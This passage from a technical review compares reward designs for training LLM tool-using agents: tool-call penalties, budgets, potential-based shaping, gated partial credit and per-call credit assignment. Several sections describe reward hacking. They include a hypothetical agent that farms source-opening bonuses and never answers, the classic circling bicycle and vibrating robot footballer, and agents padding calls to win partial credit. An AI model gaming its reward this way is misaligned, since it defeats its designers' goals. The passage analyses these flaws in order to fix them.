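where $N_{\min}$ is the fewest calls among the correct attempts and $d$ is the share of the group that failed. With $\beta = 0.1$, an attempt that took five calls when the cheapest took two would keep 81% of its reward if 12 of 16 attempts succeeded, and 97% if only two did. The price is therefore low while the agent is still learning a task and rises as it gets better. Chen and colleagues also make at least two of every 16 attempts work without tools, to find out whether the task needs them at all.

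On question-answering tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with this method averaged 2.08 tool calls, compared with 2.87 after ordinary GRPO. Its F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, rose from 46.8 to 51.6. On mathematics it also scored higher, but it made slightly more calls (0.99 against 0.96). The method also changes how much weight each token gets in training, so these gains don't all come from the price on tool calls.

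For each question, *LightSearcher* (Lan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records the fewest calls that have led to a correct answer so far in training, rather than within one group, and reduces a bonus for every call above that number. Its agent made 39.6% fewer searches than a comparable agent called ReSearch, with about the same accuracy, though it also received written advice based on its earlier attempts.

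All these standards are vulnerable to lucky guesses. If one attempt makes no calls and happens to be right, $N_{\min}$ drops to 0, and every attempt that looked up the answer seems wasteful. When the standard is set separately for each group, this effect lasts one update. Lan and colleagues' record can only go down, so a lucky guess lowers it for the rest of training.

### Charging only when the agent can do without the tool

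In *Translate-R1*, Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) studied a translation tool, for which lucky guesses matter a great deal. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on tasks in 22 languages and let it request up to two translations per task from a much larger model. Qwen3-4B needs no translation for a question in French but often can't understand one in Hausa. With no penalty for requests, it learned to request translations for almost everything except instruction-following tasks.

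They first added a charge that compares correct attempts with one another:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda \tilde w_i$$

Here $\tilde w_i$ is the attempt's cost relative to the average correct attempt in the group, so correct attempts with below-average costs get a bonus, offset by a penalty on those with above-average costs. Jayarao and colleagues adapted this from OTC and from NVIDIA's report on its Nemotron 3 Nano model, which applied the same idea to response length. In low-resource languages, the cost penalty led to what they call a cascade. The model occasionally guessed correctly without translating, the penalty made translation less likely, and eventually the model hardly translated even when it couldn't understand the question.

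Their solution is a gate that applies the charge only if at least $K$ attempts in the group are correct without the tool. Suppose eight attempts at a four-option question don't use the tool. If the model is guessing, at least one of them is right 90% of the time, but six or more are right only 0.4% of the time. If the model understands the language and is right 90% of the time, six or more are right in 96% of groups. A gate with $K = 6$ would therefore charge for translation where it is unnecessary and almost never where the model is guessing, without needing labels for which languages the model understands.

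The table compares four penalties: a flat penalty, OTC, and the ungated and gated group comparisons. It gives the average score, followed by the calls made as a percentage of the two allowed. "High" and "low" describe how much text exists in the languages.

| Training | Multiple choice, high | Multiple choice, low | Mathematics, low |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 (0%) | 49.3 (1%) | 30.1 (7%) |
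| Free tool | 82.3 (77%) | 76.0 (66%) | 62.8 (93%) |
| Flat price | 82.0 (0%) | 48.7 (1%) | 51.5 (28%) |
| OTC | 82.7 (0%) | 50.2 (2%) | 42.2 (23%) |
| Gated | 80.7 (20%) | 74.5 (48%) | 61.2 (56%) |

On multiple-choice questions in low-resource languages, the flat price, OTC and the ungated comparison all eliminated the tool's benefit. The gated policy kept nearly all of it and made fewer calls than the policy with no price on calls, but lost one or two points in languages where the model hardly needed translation.

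With the ungated methods, every size of charge that Jayarao and colleagues tried led to about the same low level of tool use. They attribute this to the lucky guesses. Their training method also scores each attempt relative to its group, so the cancellation described above would produce the same pattern, and both causes may be at work.

This is the most direct comparison of cost terms here, but it covers only one kind of tool and at most two calls per task. A larger problem for a research agent is that the gate tests only whether the agent can complete the task without any tools. No model can be expected to know nine countries' growth in electricity use from memory, so on the Baltic question the gate would stay closed, and the agent could waste fifteen calls without penalty.

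### A fixed budget for each task

To measure waste, Ye and colleagues first collected 221 attempts at GAIA questions by Qwen3.5 models with 9 and 27 billion weights. Another model judged whether each call could be removed, either by deleting it or by merging it with a neighbouring one. At least one call was removable in 82.8% of the attempts, with similar shares for the smaller model (85.7%) and the larger (80.2%). Of all calls, 68.0% were removable.

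The judge may be too strict, because it sees the whole attempt, while the agent couldn't have known beforehand which searches would turn out to be useless. But many of the calls were clearly redundant. In a later set of 7,964 calls, a simple text comparison identified 1,307 that nearly duplicated an earlier call and its result, and the judge marked 99.8% of those as removable.

Ye and colleagues sorted the wasted calls into three kinds, and the most common kind had the lowest error rate. Of the attempts with removable calls, 91% included calls that added no new information, and 42% of those attempts gave wrong answers. Repeated calls appeared in 63%, and 68% of those attempts were wrong. In 42%, the agent ignored a useful clue and searched elsewhere, and 74% of those attempts were wrong. One agent made 20 calls, only five of which advanced the task, and never answered. Six of its searches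 returned a link to the table it needed, but it never opened the link.

The training method CARE-PO gives each task a reference budget $B$, an estimate of how many calls the task needs. Before training, a judge model takes a successful attempt at the task, cuts it down to the essential steps and lists the evidence they require. After a check by a second prompt, the number of steps becomes the budget. The budget then stays fixed, so it doesn't get stricter as the agent improves, and a lucky guess can't lower it.

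The cost of an attempt, measured in budgets, is

$$u = \frac{N + N_{\text{repeat}}}{B} + (1 - \text{Cov})$$

where $N_{\text{repeat}}$ counts calls that exactly repeat an earlier one, so that repeats cost double, and Cov is the share of the listed evidence that the agent found. The reward is the product of a value for the result and a factor for efficiency:

$$R = V \cdot \big[1 + 0.5 \tanh(\gamma(1 - u))\big]$$

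$V$ is 1 for a correct answer. For a wrong one it is $b \cdot \text{Cov}$, with $b$ below one third, so a failed attempt gets some credit for evidence. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, which keeps the efficiency factor between 0.5 and 1.5, and $\gamma$ sets how steep it is. For a budget of 5, with $\gamma = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the rewards are:

| Attempt | Cost $u$ | Reward |
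|---|---|---|
| Right, 3 calls, all the evidence | 0.6 | 1.19 |
| Right, 5 calls, all the evidence | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Right, no calls and no evidence | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Right, 10 calls, all the evidence | 2.0 | 0.62 |
| Right, 10 calls including 4 repeats, all the evidence | 2.8 | 0.53 |
| Right, 20 calls, all the evidence | 4.0 | 0.50 |
| Wrong, 5 calls, half the evidence | 1.5 | 0.08 |
| Wrong, no calls | 1.0 | 0 |

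A lucky guess earns no more than an answer that used the full budget, and less than one that found all the evidence in three calls. Near the budget, an extra call lowers the reward by about 0.10, far more than the flat penalties above. With a budget of 10 calls, it would lower the reward by 0.05. A correct answer always keeps at least half its value, however many calls the agent makes, so every correct attempt earns more than every wrong one.

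This guarantee applies to single attempts, but training maximises the average reward. Ignoring partial credit, a policy that answers 60% of these questions in ten calls averages 0.37, while one that answers 50% in five calls averages 0.50. Training therefore favours the less accurate policy, as it can with a flat penalty.

The reward alone also provides no training signal when every attempt in a group makes no calls and fails, since all the rewards are 0. Ye and colleagues therefore add the original successful attempt to each group of eight as a ninth member. If it earns 0.55, the eight failures get advantages of about −0.35 instead of 0, so training discourages them. The added attempt never gets a negative advantage, so the agent can learn to imitate it when doing badly but isn't trained away from it when doing well.

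Finally, they train one model with two settings. The reward penalizes tool calls more steeply when the prompt has a "low effort" tag, and less steeply, with more partial credit, when it has a "high effort" tag. The table gives success rates and the average number of tool calls on GAIA's 165 validation questions, averaged over three runs. Ye and colleagues implemented OTC-PO themselves.

| Model size | Before training | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
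|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27.5%, 8.3 calls | 28.1%, 4.1 calls | 31.9%, 5.0 calls | 31.9%, 7.6 calls |
| 9 billion | 40.2%, 8.3 calls | 40.6%, 5.0 calls | 39.8%, 3.4 calls | 43.8%, 4.4 calls |
| 27 billion | 51.3%, 10.7 calls | 52.1%, 5.6 calls | 57.4%, 5.2 calls | 54.7%, 6.1 calls |

CARE-PO improved both the success rate and the number of calls in five of the six cases. In the sixth, calls fell by 59% and the success rate hardly changed. The high-effort setting had a higher success rate than the low-effort setting only in the 9-billion-parameter model, so the two settings mostly control the number of calls.

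Low effort saved calls mainly by reducing how often the model reached the 20-call limit. The 9-billion-parameter model originally reached it on 15.6% of questions, and almost all of those attempts gave wrong answers. With low effort, this fell to 1.4%, and the drop accounts for 58.5% of the calls saved. But the judge considered 21% of the removed calls necessary.

The 27-billion-parameter model trained with OTC-PO collapsed to 0.01 tool calls per attempt after step 300 of 500, and the results in the table come from an earlier checkpoint. In a longer run of 1,000 steps, it again stopped calling tools and its training success rate fell, while CARE-PO levelled off at about three calls. The smaller OTC-PO models didn't collapse in this way. Together with Jayarao and colleagues' results, this is fairly good evidence that comparing attempts within a group is fragile, though in both cases the developers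 of a competing method ran the test.

CARE-PO did less well on four other sets of questions that were not in its training data, most of which need only two facts. The 4- and 27-billion-parameter models kept their accuracy while making fewer calls, but the 9-billion model lost accuracy on all four sets with both low and high effort. On 2WikiMultihopQA, its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 63.2% with low effort and to 70.4% with high effort. OTC-PO scored 70.6% there, and at this size it beat CARE-PO on all four sets by Ye and colleagues' combined measure of success and calls. With low effort, the 9-billion model made 23% as many calls as before training, the largest cut of the three sizes. These short tasks had few unnecessary calls to remove, so training also removed calls that the model needed.

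Jayarao and colleagues' gate needs no preparation, but it can't penalize calls on tasks that always need tools. CARE-PO can, but it needs a successful attempt and a gradable answer for every training task. Its final training set had only 300 tasks, all with budgets of 3 to 5 calls, so it remains untested on tasks that need a hundred calls.

### Asking for fewer calls

Ye and colleagues tried the much easier approach of asking the agent to use fewer calls, by stating a budget in the prompt of the untrained 9-billion-parameter model. Its success rate on GAIA fell from 40.2% to 35.4%, and its calls rose slightly, from 8.3 to 8.5.

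*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts on tasks designed to be easy, medium or hard without a tool. Telling models to use tools "only if necessary" made almost no difference. Telling them that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly reduced needed and unneeded calls alike. For a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones for each call saved per task. The largest model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, gained slightly on easy and medium tasks and lost almost nothing on hard ones. So prompts may work for more capable models, but neither paper tested the best models of 2026.

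The smaller models seem to have the information they need to judge when a tool is necessary. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations, recorded before the models wrote anything, to predict whether a model would fail without the tool. Given one task where the model would fail and one where it wouldn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89 to 96% of the time. When the researchers used its prediction to write the first sentence of the model's response, tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%. Training can succeed where a prompt fails, and this may be because it can teach a model to act on information it already has.

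### Limiting the average cost

In all the methods above, the designer sets the strength of the charge before training, without knowing how many calls the trained agent will make. Constrained optimisation turns this around. The designer sets a limit $B$ on the average number of calls, and the training procedure finds the price:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{task}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[N] \le B$$

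The standard method subtracts $\lambda N$ from the reward, as a flat price does, but adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ after each round of training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\bar N - B)\big)$$

$\bar N$ is the average number of calls in the latest round and $\eta$ is a small step size. If the limit is 8 calls, the agent averages 12 and $\eta$ is 0.001, the price rises by 0.004. Once the average drops below 8, the price falls.

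Of the two policies from the start, one answers 60% of questions correctly with ten calls each and the other answers 50% with three. With a fixed price per call, the first earns more reward if the price is below about 0.014, and the second earns more if it is above. With a limit of five calls on average, the best mixture uses the ten-call policy on two sevenths of the questions and the three-call policy on the rest, and answers 52.9% correctly. A limit on the average also lets the agent make 30 calls on a hard question if it makes fewer on easy ones, which a fixed limit per question would not.

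Under GRPO, the cancellation would spoil this. If $\lambda N$ goes into the reward before normalisation, then in every group with identical outcomes a multiplier of 0.0001 has the same effect as one of 0.1, and the price can't be lowered gradually. The designer can avoid this by normalising the task reward and the calls separately, much as Fang and Sun do, and combining them afterwards:

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{task}} - \lambda A_i^{\text{calls}}$$

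With $\lambda = 0.1$, successful attempts with 4, 6, 8 and 10 tool calls would get +0.13, +0.04, −0.04 and −0.13, respectively. Halving $\lambda$ would halve these values.

None of the methods tested above adjusts its penalty in this way, so the argument for doing so here is mathematical. The adjustment would at least stop penalizing an agent whose calls fell toward zero, because the average would be far below the limit and $\lambda$ would drop to 0. But $\lambda$ can't become negative, so nothing would push the agent to start calling again. If the agent had stopped using its tools and every attempt failed, it would need successful examples from elsewhere, such as those Ye and colleagues add to each group.

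## Adding rewards for intermediate progress

If an agent always fails a task, penalizing its tool calls will not teach it to succeed. The usual remedy is reward shaping, which adds rewards for steps that tend to come before success, such as finding a useful source or running a program without an error. This lets the agent learn from failed attempts, but it also gives the agent a second way to earn reward, so the behavior that earns the most may no longer be what the designer wanted.

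### How a bonus changes the task

Suppose the agent earns 1 for the right answer to a research question, plus 0.1 for every new source it opens. It has 40 steps, and each step is either a tool call or the final answer. Opening five sources and answering correctly earns 1.5, while opening a new source at every step and never answering earns 4.0. The best plan is to open 39 sources and answer on the last step, which earns 4.9. Without a step limit, the best plan is never to answer, unless future rewards are heavily discounted. Opening sources forever is worth $0.1/(1-\gamma)$, which is more than an immediate right answer for any discount factor $\gamma$ above 0.9.

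The bonus can also reverse the training signal within a group. Suppose one of four attempts answers correctly after opening three sources, while the others open 15 sources each and fail. The rewards are 1.3, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5, so GRPO gives the only correct answer an advantage of −1.73. A bonus of 0.01 would fix this group. But if all four attempts fail after opening different numbers of sources, the size of the bonus cancels when GRPO normalizes the rewards, as it does for a fixed penalty per call. On tasks the agent never solves, even a tiny bonus therefore trains it to open more sources as strongly as a large bonus would.

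Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe two early cases of this problem. An agent riding a simulated bicycle earned points for moving toward its goal and lost none for moving away, so it learned to ride in small circles near the start. A robot footballer earned points for touching the ball, so it learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

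Ng, Harada and Russell's solution begins with a potential, $\Phi(s)$, a number that the designer assigns to each state to indicate how promising it is. The added reward for moving from one state to the next is the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

The bicycle would earn points for approaching the goal and lose them again for moving away, so riding in circles would gain it nothing. Over an attempt of $T$ steps, the added rewards sum to

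$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F_t = \big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for every attempt at a given task. If the potential of every final state is 0, shaping changes every attempt's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

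By the theorem's converse, any added reward that can't be written in this form changes the best policy for some combination of environment and task reward. Such a reward may still be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer has to check.

In the source example, let the potential be 0.1 times the number of sources opened, and 0 once the attempt is over, with no discounting. The agent still earns 0.1 as soon as it opens each source, but the last step subtracts all of these bonuses. After five sources, the reward at the last step is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for a right answer and −0.5 for a wrong one.

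| Attempt | Total with a plain bonus | Total with a potential |
|---|---|---|
| 5 sources, right answer | 1.5 | 1 |
| 39 sources, right answer | 4.9 | 1 |
| 40 sources, no answer | 4.0 | 0 |
| 5 sources, wrong answer | 0.5 | 0 |
| No sources, wrong guess | 0 | 0 |

The final potential has to be 0 no matter how the attempt ends. If the software removes the bonuses when the agent answers but not when it runs out of steps, the attempt with 40 sources still earns 4.0 in bonuses, and the agent again has a reason never to answer.

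The second column of totals is identical to the success-only reward. Plain GRPO uses only totals, so adding a potential would change nothing, and a group of failures would still produce advantages of zero. The methods that benefit are those that learn from each reward as it arrives, such as Q-learning or a policy trained with a value model. For Q-learning, *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that adding a potential has the same effect as adding $\Phi(s)$ to the starting values in the table. A potential is therefore another way to choose the starting values, which mattered so much for the mouse in the maze.

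Plain GRPO can learn from failed attempts only if their total rewards differ, and the theorem does not cover any reward that makes them differ.

### Rewards found by trial and error

In practice, designers often pick a few bonuses, train a policy, look at its behaviour and adjust the numbers. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) applied eight simple checks to published self-driving rewards produced this way and found flaws in nearly all of them. One check is whether the reward includes shaping that might change the best policy. Another is whether it ranks a drive that ends in a crash below one in which the car never sets off, which some of the rewards failed to do.

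Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this process in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. Their test task was a small grid world where a simulated animal has to keep itself fed but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. They found that a reward tuned for one learning algorithm, or one group of settings, could work badly with another. They also watched reinforcement-learning experts design rewards for this task. The experts typically scored each situation by how good it was on its own. This led to rewards that specified the wrong task, because a learning algorithm maximises the total reward over many steps. The bonus for sources has the same flaw. Opening a source is a good thing to do, and 0.1 seems modest next to 1, but the agent can collect the bonus forty times, for a total of 4.

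### Bonuses and a penalty in theorem proving

*TacticZero* (Wu, Walder and colleagues, 2021) penalised failure to discourage a tool-using agent from piling up progress that didn't lead to a proof. Before LLM agents were common, it trained a policy to prove theorems with HOL4, a program that checks formal proofs. At each step, the policy applied a command that could solve the current goal or split it into subgoals. It earned 0.1 for generating new subgoals, 0.2 for solving one, and −0.1 for anything else. A complete proof earned 5, or 15 if the theorem had been harder than average to prove, and a failed attempt earned −5.

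An attempt lasted at most 50 steps, so a policy that only generated subgoals could earn about 5 before discounting, just enough to cancel the penalty. Even this was hard to achieve, because repeating a command eventually stopped changing the goals, and a step that left them unchanged subtracted 0.1. The trained system proved 132 of 268 test theorems, while E, the best of three automated provers given all the available facts, proved 68. This result doesn't isolate the effect of the bonuses, because the system had other components, including a memory of past proofs that it replayed after failures.

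### Partial credit for tool calls

Many newer designs compare the agent's tool calls with a reference solution and give partial credit for each part that matches. Suppose the correct call is a population search with the country set to Latvia and the year to 2010. A reward might give 0.4 for the right tool, 0.3 for the right argument names (country and year) and 0.3 for the right values. If the agent searches for rainfall in Latvia in 2010, it gets 0.6 for a useless call. If it chooses the population search but mislabels an argument, it gets only 0.4, so the reward favours the wrong tool.

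Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *MATCH*, remove this leak with gates. The score for a call is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.4 + 0.3\,\mathbb{1}[\text{names match}] + 0.3\,\mathbb{1}[\text{names and values match}] & \text{if the tool is right} \\ 0 & \text{if the tool is wrong} \end{cases}$$

where "names" are the names of the arguments. The rainfall search now earns nothing, and the population search with the wrong year earns 0.7.

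They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model separately on the gated reward, an additive reward from earlier work and an all-or-nothing reward, each with and without their method for selecting tasks of suitable difficulty. The table gives accuracy in percent on two tests of tool calling, API-Bank and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL).

| Reward | API-Bank, selected tasks | API-Bank, all tasks | BFCL, selected tasks | BFCL, all tasks |
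|---|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 64.8 | 60.5 | 57.4 | 53.9 |
| Additive | 65.3 | 64.3 | 60.1 | 57.7 |
| Gated | 72.2 | 66.7 | 62.9 | 59.6 |

The gated reward came first in all four comparisons, but it beat the additive reward by only about two points when the model trained on all tasks. Liu and colleagues also split longer conversations into single decisions for training, so the experiment tests whether gating improves individual tool calls, but not whether it helps an agent plan a sequence of them.

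A gate can also put the stages of a whole attempt in order. Su, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Agentic RL with Progressive Reward Shaping and Value-based Sampling Policy Optimization*, trained question-answering agents with a reward of the form

$$R = R_1 + \mathbb{1}[R_1 \ge \epsilon_1]\,\sigma(R_2) + \mathbb{1}[R_1 \ge \epsilon_1,\ R_2 \ge \epsilon_2]\,\sigma(R_3) + \dots$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes each later reward into the range from 0 to 1. In their version for short answers, $R_1$ checks whether the software can read the agent's tool calls and final answer. Only if it can does the agent earn anything for the answer's overlap with the correct one.

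Under a 0-or-1 reward, about 60% of the tasks in each batch gave no training signal, and the staged reward greatly reduced that share. Accuracy, however, rose by less than one percentage point. The share of long answers that matched the reference rose from 72.6% to 73.0% for a 14-billion-parameter model. On short answers, accuracy rose from 33.9% to 34.8% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 38.6% to 39.0% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The share of answers without hallucinations rose much more, from 69% to 84% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Nearly all of that gain came from questions with several parts, and results on the other two question types got slightly worse. GRPO turns even a small difference in reward into a full-sized update, so many of the new signals may have taught the agents little about finding the right answer.

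### When credit for coverage encourages extra calls

The gated score in *MATCH* has no penalty for calls that match nothing in the reference solution, so an agent can make extra calls in the hope that one of them matches. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, address this problem. They trained models on 20 simulated services, including a bank and an email account, with 343 tools in total. Half a point of their reward is for coverage, the share of the reference steps that the agent completes in a valid order. The rest is for calls that run without errors, the right tools and the right argument values, minus a penalty for excess calls:

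$$R_{\text{eff}} = -0.5 \cdot \frac{\max(0,\ N - B)}{B}, \qquad B = n + \lceil 0.5\,n \rceil$$

Here $N$ is the number of calls the agent makes and $n$ is the number in the reference solution. A task with four reference calls has a budget $B$ of six, so the agent can make two exploratory calls without penalty. The penalty has a weight of 0.15 in the total reward, so each call above six lowers the reward by 0.0125. Completing one more of the four reference steps adds 0.125. On these two terms alone, an extra call raises the expected reward if it has more than a 10% chance of completing a missing step. The penalty therefore discourages random calls but still allows many speculative ones.

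To test the penalty, Abdelaziz and colleagues retrained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without it. The score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks fell from 29.0 to 25.0. When they kept the penalty but removed the free calls ($B = n$), the score fell to 22.4. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, removing the penalty barely changed the score (28.6 against 28.5), but removing only the free calls reduced it to 25.5.

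These results suggest that a strict call budget can be worse than none, but they are shaky. When the researchers kept the full reward but had a different model write the training conversations, the same BFCL score fell to 22.6, a drop about as large as any in the reward tests. They described the difference between the results with the two conversation-writing models as within noise. They also argue that rewards for coverage make agents verbose, but they don't report how many calls the model made when they trained it without the penalty.

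### Two experiments with travel plans

The best evidence on intermediate rewards comes from TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent searches a database of flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions and then writes an itinerary. A program checks commonsense rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice, and the user's own requirements, such as a budget. A plan succeeds only if it passes every check. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Planner-R1*, and Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, used GRPO to compare nearly the same four rewards:

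- The detailed reward adds the share of commonsense rules met, the share of user requirements met, a point for meeting all of the former, a point for meeting all of the latter, and a point for success.
- The category reward keeps only the last three points.
- The final reward gives a point for success and nothing else.
- The staged reward starts as the detailed reward and ends as the final one.

Both papers call the tasks long-horizon, but the successful attempts Wu and colleagues collected from a larger model averaged only 9.2 tool calls. The table gives success rates in percent on 1,000 test tasks before and after training.

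| Model | Before | Detailed | Category | Final | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, 8 billion weights | 0.0 | 39.9 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 27.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 32 billion | 0.6 | 42.3 | 44.1 | 44.3 | 47.0 |
| Wu and colleagues, 1.5 billion | 6.9 | 33.1 | 30.1 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Wu and colleagues, 3 billion | 12.2 | 47.0 | 48.2 | 46.6 | 49.9 |
| Wu and colleagues, 7 billion | 19.7 | 62.8 | 58.9 | 60.9 | 57.0 |

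The clearest result is in the first row. Zhu and colleagues trained five copies of each model with each reward. All five copies of the 8-billion-weight model collapsed under the final reward, and three collapsed under the category reward. With the detailed reward, the same model nearly matched one four times its size. After longer training on that reward, the two were practically equal, at 56.4% and 56.9%, and the smaller one needed 3.5 times less computation to reach 90% of the larger model's peak.

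For the 32-billion-parameter model, the choice of reward made no statistically significant difference, but results varied more from run to run under the final reward. Its 95% confidence interval was ±14 points, compared with ±8 for the detailed reward and ±7 for the staged one.

Both papers attribute such differences mainly to model size, with smaller models needing more guidance. But Wu and colleagues' smallest model had only 1.5 billion weights and learned almost as well from the final reward as from the staged one, probably because they first trained their models to imitate 1,198 successful attempts by a larger model. With a starting success rate of 6.9%, about 44% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one success. At 0.6%, about 5% do, which was evidently enough for the 32-billion model. At zero, the final reward has nothing to reinforce. The starting success rate therefore seems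 to explain the results better than size does, though the two experiments also used different model families and training data.

Wu and colleagues' results don't really support their conclusion that feedback on the outcome alone is insufficient. They base it on the final reward never being the best at any model size, but it trailed the best reward by only 1.1, 3.3 and 1.9 points. They report no error bars, and Zhu and colleagues' repeated runs differed by much more than these gaps. The staged reward was also the worst of the four for the 7-billion-parameter model.

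The training algorithm and the difficulty of the training tasks mattered at least as much as the choice of reward. With the category reward, switching the 1.5-billion model from GRPO to DAPO, the variant that filters out groups with identical rewards, raised its success rate from 30.1% to 36.9%, higher than it reached with GRPO under any of the four rewards. Task difficulty had an even larger effect. Under the staged reward, the 3-billion model reached 49.9% after training on a mixture of easy, medium and hard tasks, but only 25.9% after training on hard tasks alone. Adding easier tasks is another way to make sure that some attempts succeed, and it doesn't require changing the reward.

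Zhu and colleagues state that all their rewards have the same best policy. They don't use a potential, but their claim holds for an agent that can always find a perfect plan, since a perfect plan gets the highest score under each reward. The claim can be false for an agent that has to take risks. Suppose a user has four requirements, and one policy always meets all the commonsense rules and three of the four requirements. It never succeeds, but it scores 1 + 0.75 + 1 = 2.75 under the detailed reward. Another policy finds a perfect plan half the time, for 5 points, and otherwise runs out of steps and scores 0. It averages 2.5, so it ranks below the first policy under the detailed reward.

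### Performance on unfamiliar tasks

Training an agent to satisfy a detailed checklist might make it worse at other tasks, so Zhu and colleagues also tested their models on other planning problems, on following instructions over several turns and on customer service with tools. After 2,000 steps of training with the detailed reward, both models had improved on most of the seven scores. The 32-billion-parameter model rose from 28.0% to 33.9% on τ-bench, the customer-service test. After 3,000 steps, the 8-billion-parameter model was still above its starting point on five scores, but it had fallen from 12.9% to 10.7% on trip planning and from 22.7% to 20.1% on calendar scheduling.

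Wu and colleagues compared the four rewards on seven sets of factual questions, with a Wikipedia search engine as the only tool. The table gives average accuracy in percent. "Before" refers to accuracy measured after the imitation stage.

| Model | Before | Detailed | Category | Final | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 11.5 | 24.3 | 25.6 | 21.8 | 16.9 |
| 3 billion | 30.7 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 31.6 | 35.0 |
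| 7 billion | 41.9 | 36.7 | 42.9 | 38.7 | 41.1 |

The reward that produced the best travel plans was often a poor choice for these questions. The staged reward was the best for the 1.5-billion model's travel plans and the worst for its factual answers. The detailed reward was the best for the 7-billion model's travel plans but lowered its score on the questions by 5.2 points. Only the category reward came first or second at every size. Wu and colleagues think the 7-billion model's score fell because the detailed reward made it fit the format of travel planning too closely. But the final reward, the sparsest of the four, also lowered that model's score, by 3.2 points, so too much detail can't be the whole explanation.

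## Dividing the final reward among individual tool calls

If an agent makes 29 sensible tool calls and then one fatal mistake, plain GRPO discourages all 30 calls equally. For example, if one of the four attempts in the group succeeded, every call in a failed attempt gets an advantage of −0.58. Bonuses for progress don't fix this, because GRPO uses only their total. Several newer methods instead give each call its own advantage, and they differ mainly in how they estimate which calls mattered.

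### Comparing actions taken from the same state

GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimization), which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2025, looks for moments when several attempts at a task were in the same state, such as the same page of search results. As Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Credit*, it then compares the actions that the agent took from there and adds a standardised adjustment to the ordinary advantage. In outline,

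$$A_{i,t} = A_i + \omega\, \frac{G_{i,t} - \text{mean}(G \text{ from the same state})}{\text{std}(G \text{ from the same state})}$$

where $G_{i,t}$ is the discounted return of attempt $i$ from step $t$ onward and $\omega$ is a weight.

Suppose four attempts reach the same results page. The first three open the statistics office's website. Two of them succeed, after two and four more steps, and the third fails because of a later mistake. The fourth attempt opens a blog and fails. With a discount factor of 0.95, the returns are 0.90, 0.81, 0 and 0, and the adjustments are +1.10, +0.90, −1.00 and −1.00. Opening the right website gets an average adjustment of +0.33 and opening the blog gets −1.00, so training favours the right choice. But the third attempt's choice gets −1.00 even though it was also correct.

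GiGPO needs no extra model or attempts, but it needs states that repeat. They repeat often in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores with a limited number of rooms and objects. Search agents word their queries differently and get different results, so exact matches are much rarer. When no other attempt was in the same state, the adjustment is zero and GiGPO reduces to GRPO.

### Judging each action with the outcome known

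If an action looks more likely once we know how a successful attempt ended, it probably contributed to the success. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, base their method, HCAPO, on this idea. The ideal measure is a ratio of two probabilities:

$$\rho_t = \frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{outcome})}{P(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Suppose an agent would normally search for an old census 2% of the time, but 30% of the time if it could see the final state of the successful attempt. The ratio of these probabilities is 15, so the search should get extra credit. A routine action with a 90% probability in both cases has a ratio of 1, so it should get no extra credit.

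HCAPO estimates the top half of this ratio with the agent's own model. It puts the successful final state into the prompt and computes the probability, $h_t$, that the model now gives to the action it took, averaged over the action's tokens. This requires no new text, so the scoring took only 8.3% of the training time. For the bottom half, HCAPO uses $\bar h$, the average of $h_t$ over the whole attempt:

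$$Q_{i,t} = \text{clip}\Big(\frac{h_t}{\bar h}\Big)\,\gamma^{T-t} R_i, \qquad A_{i,t} = A_i + \omega\,\frac{Q_{i,t} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $R_i$ is the final reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $Q$ in the group. In successful attempts, HCAPO replaces negative adjustments with zero.

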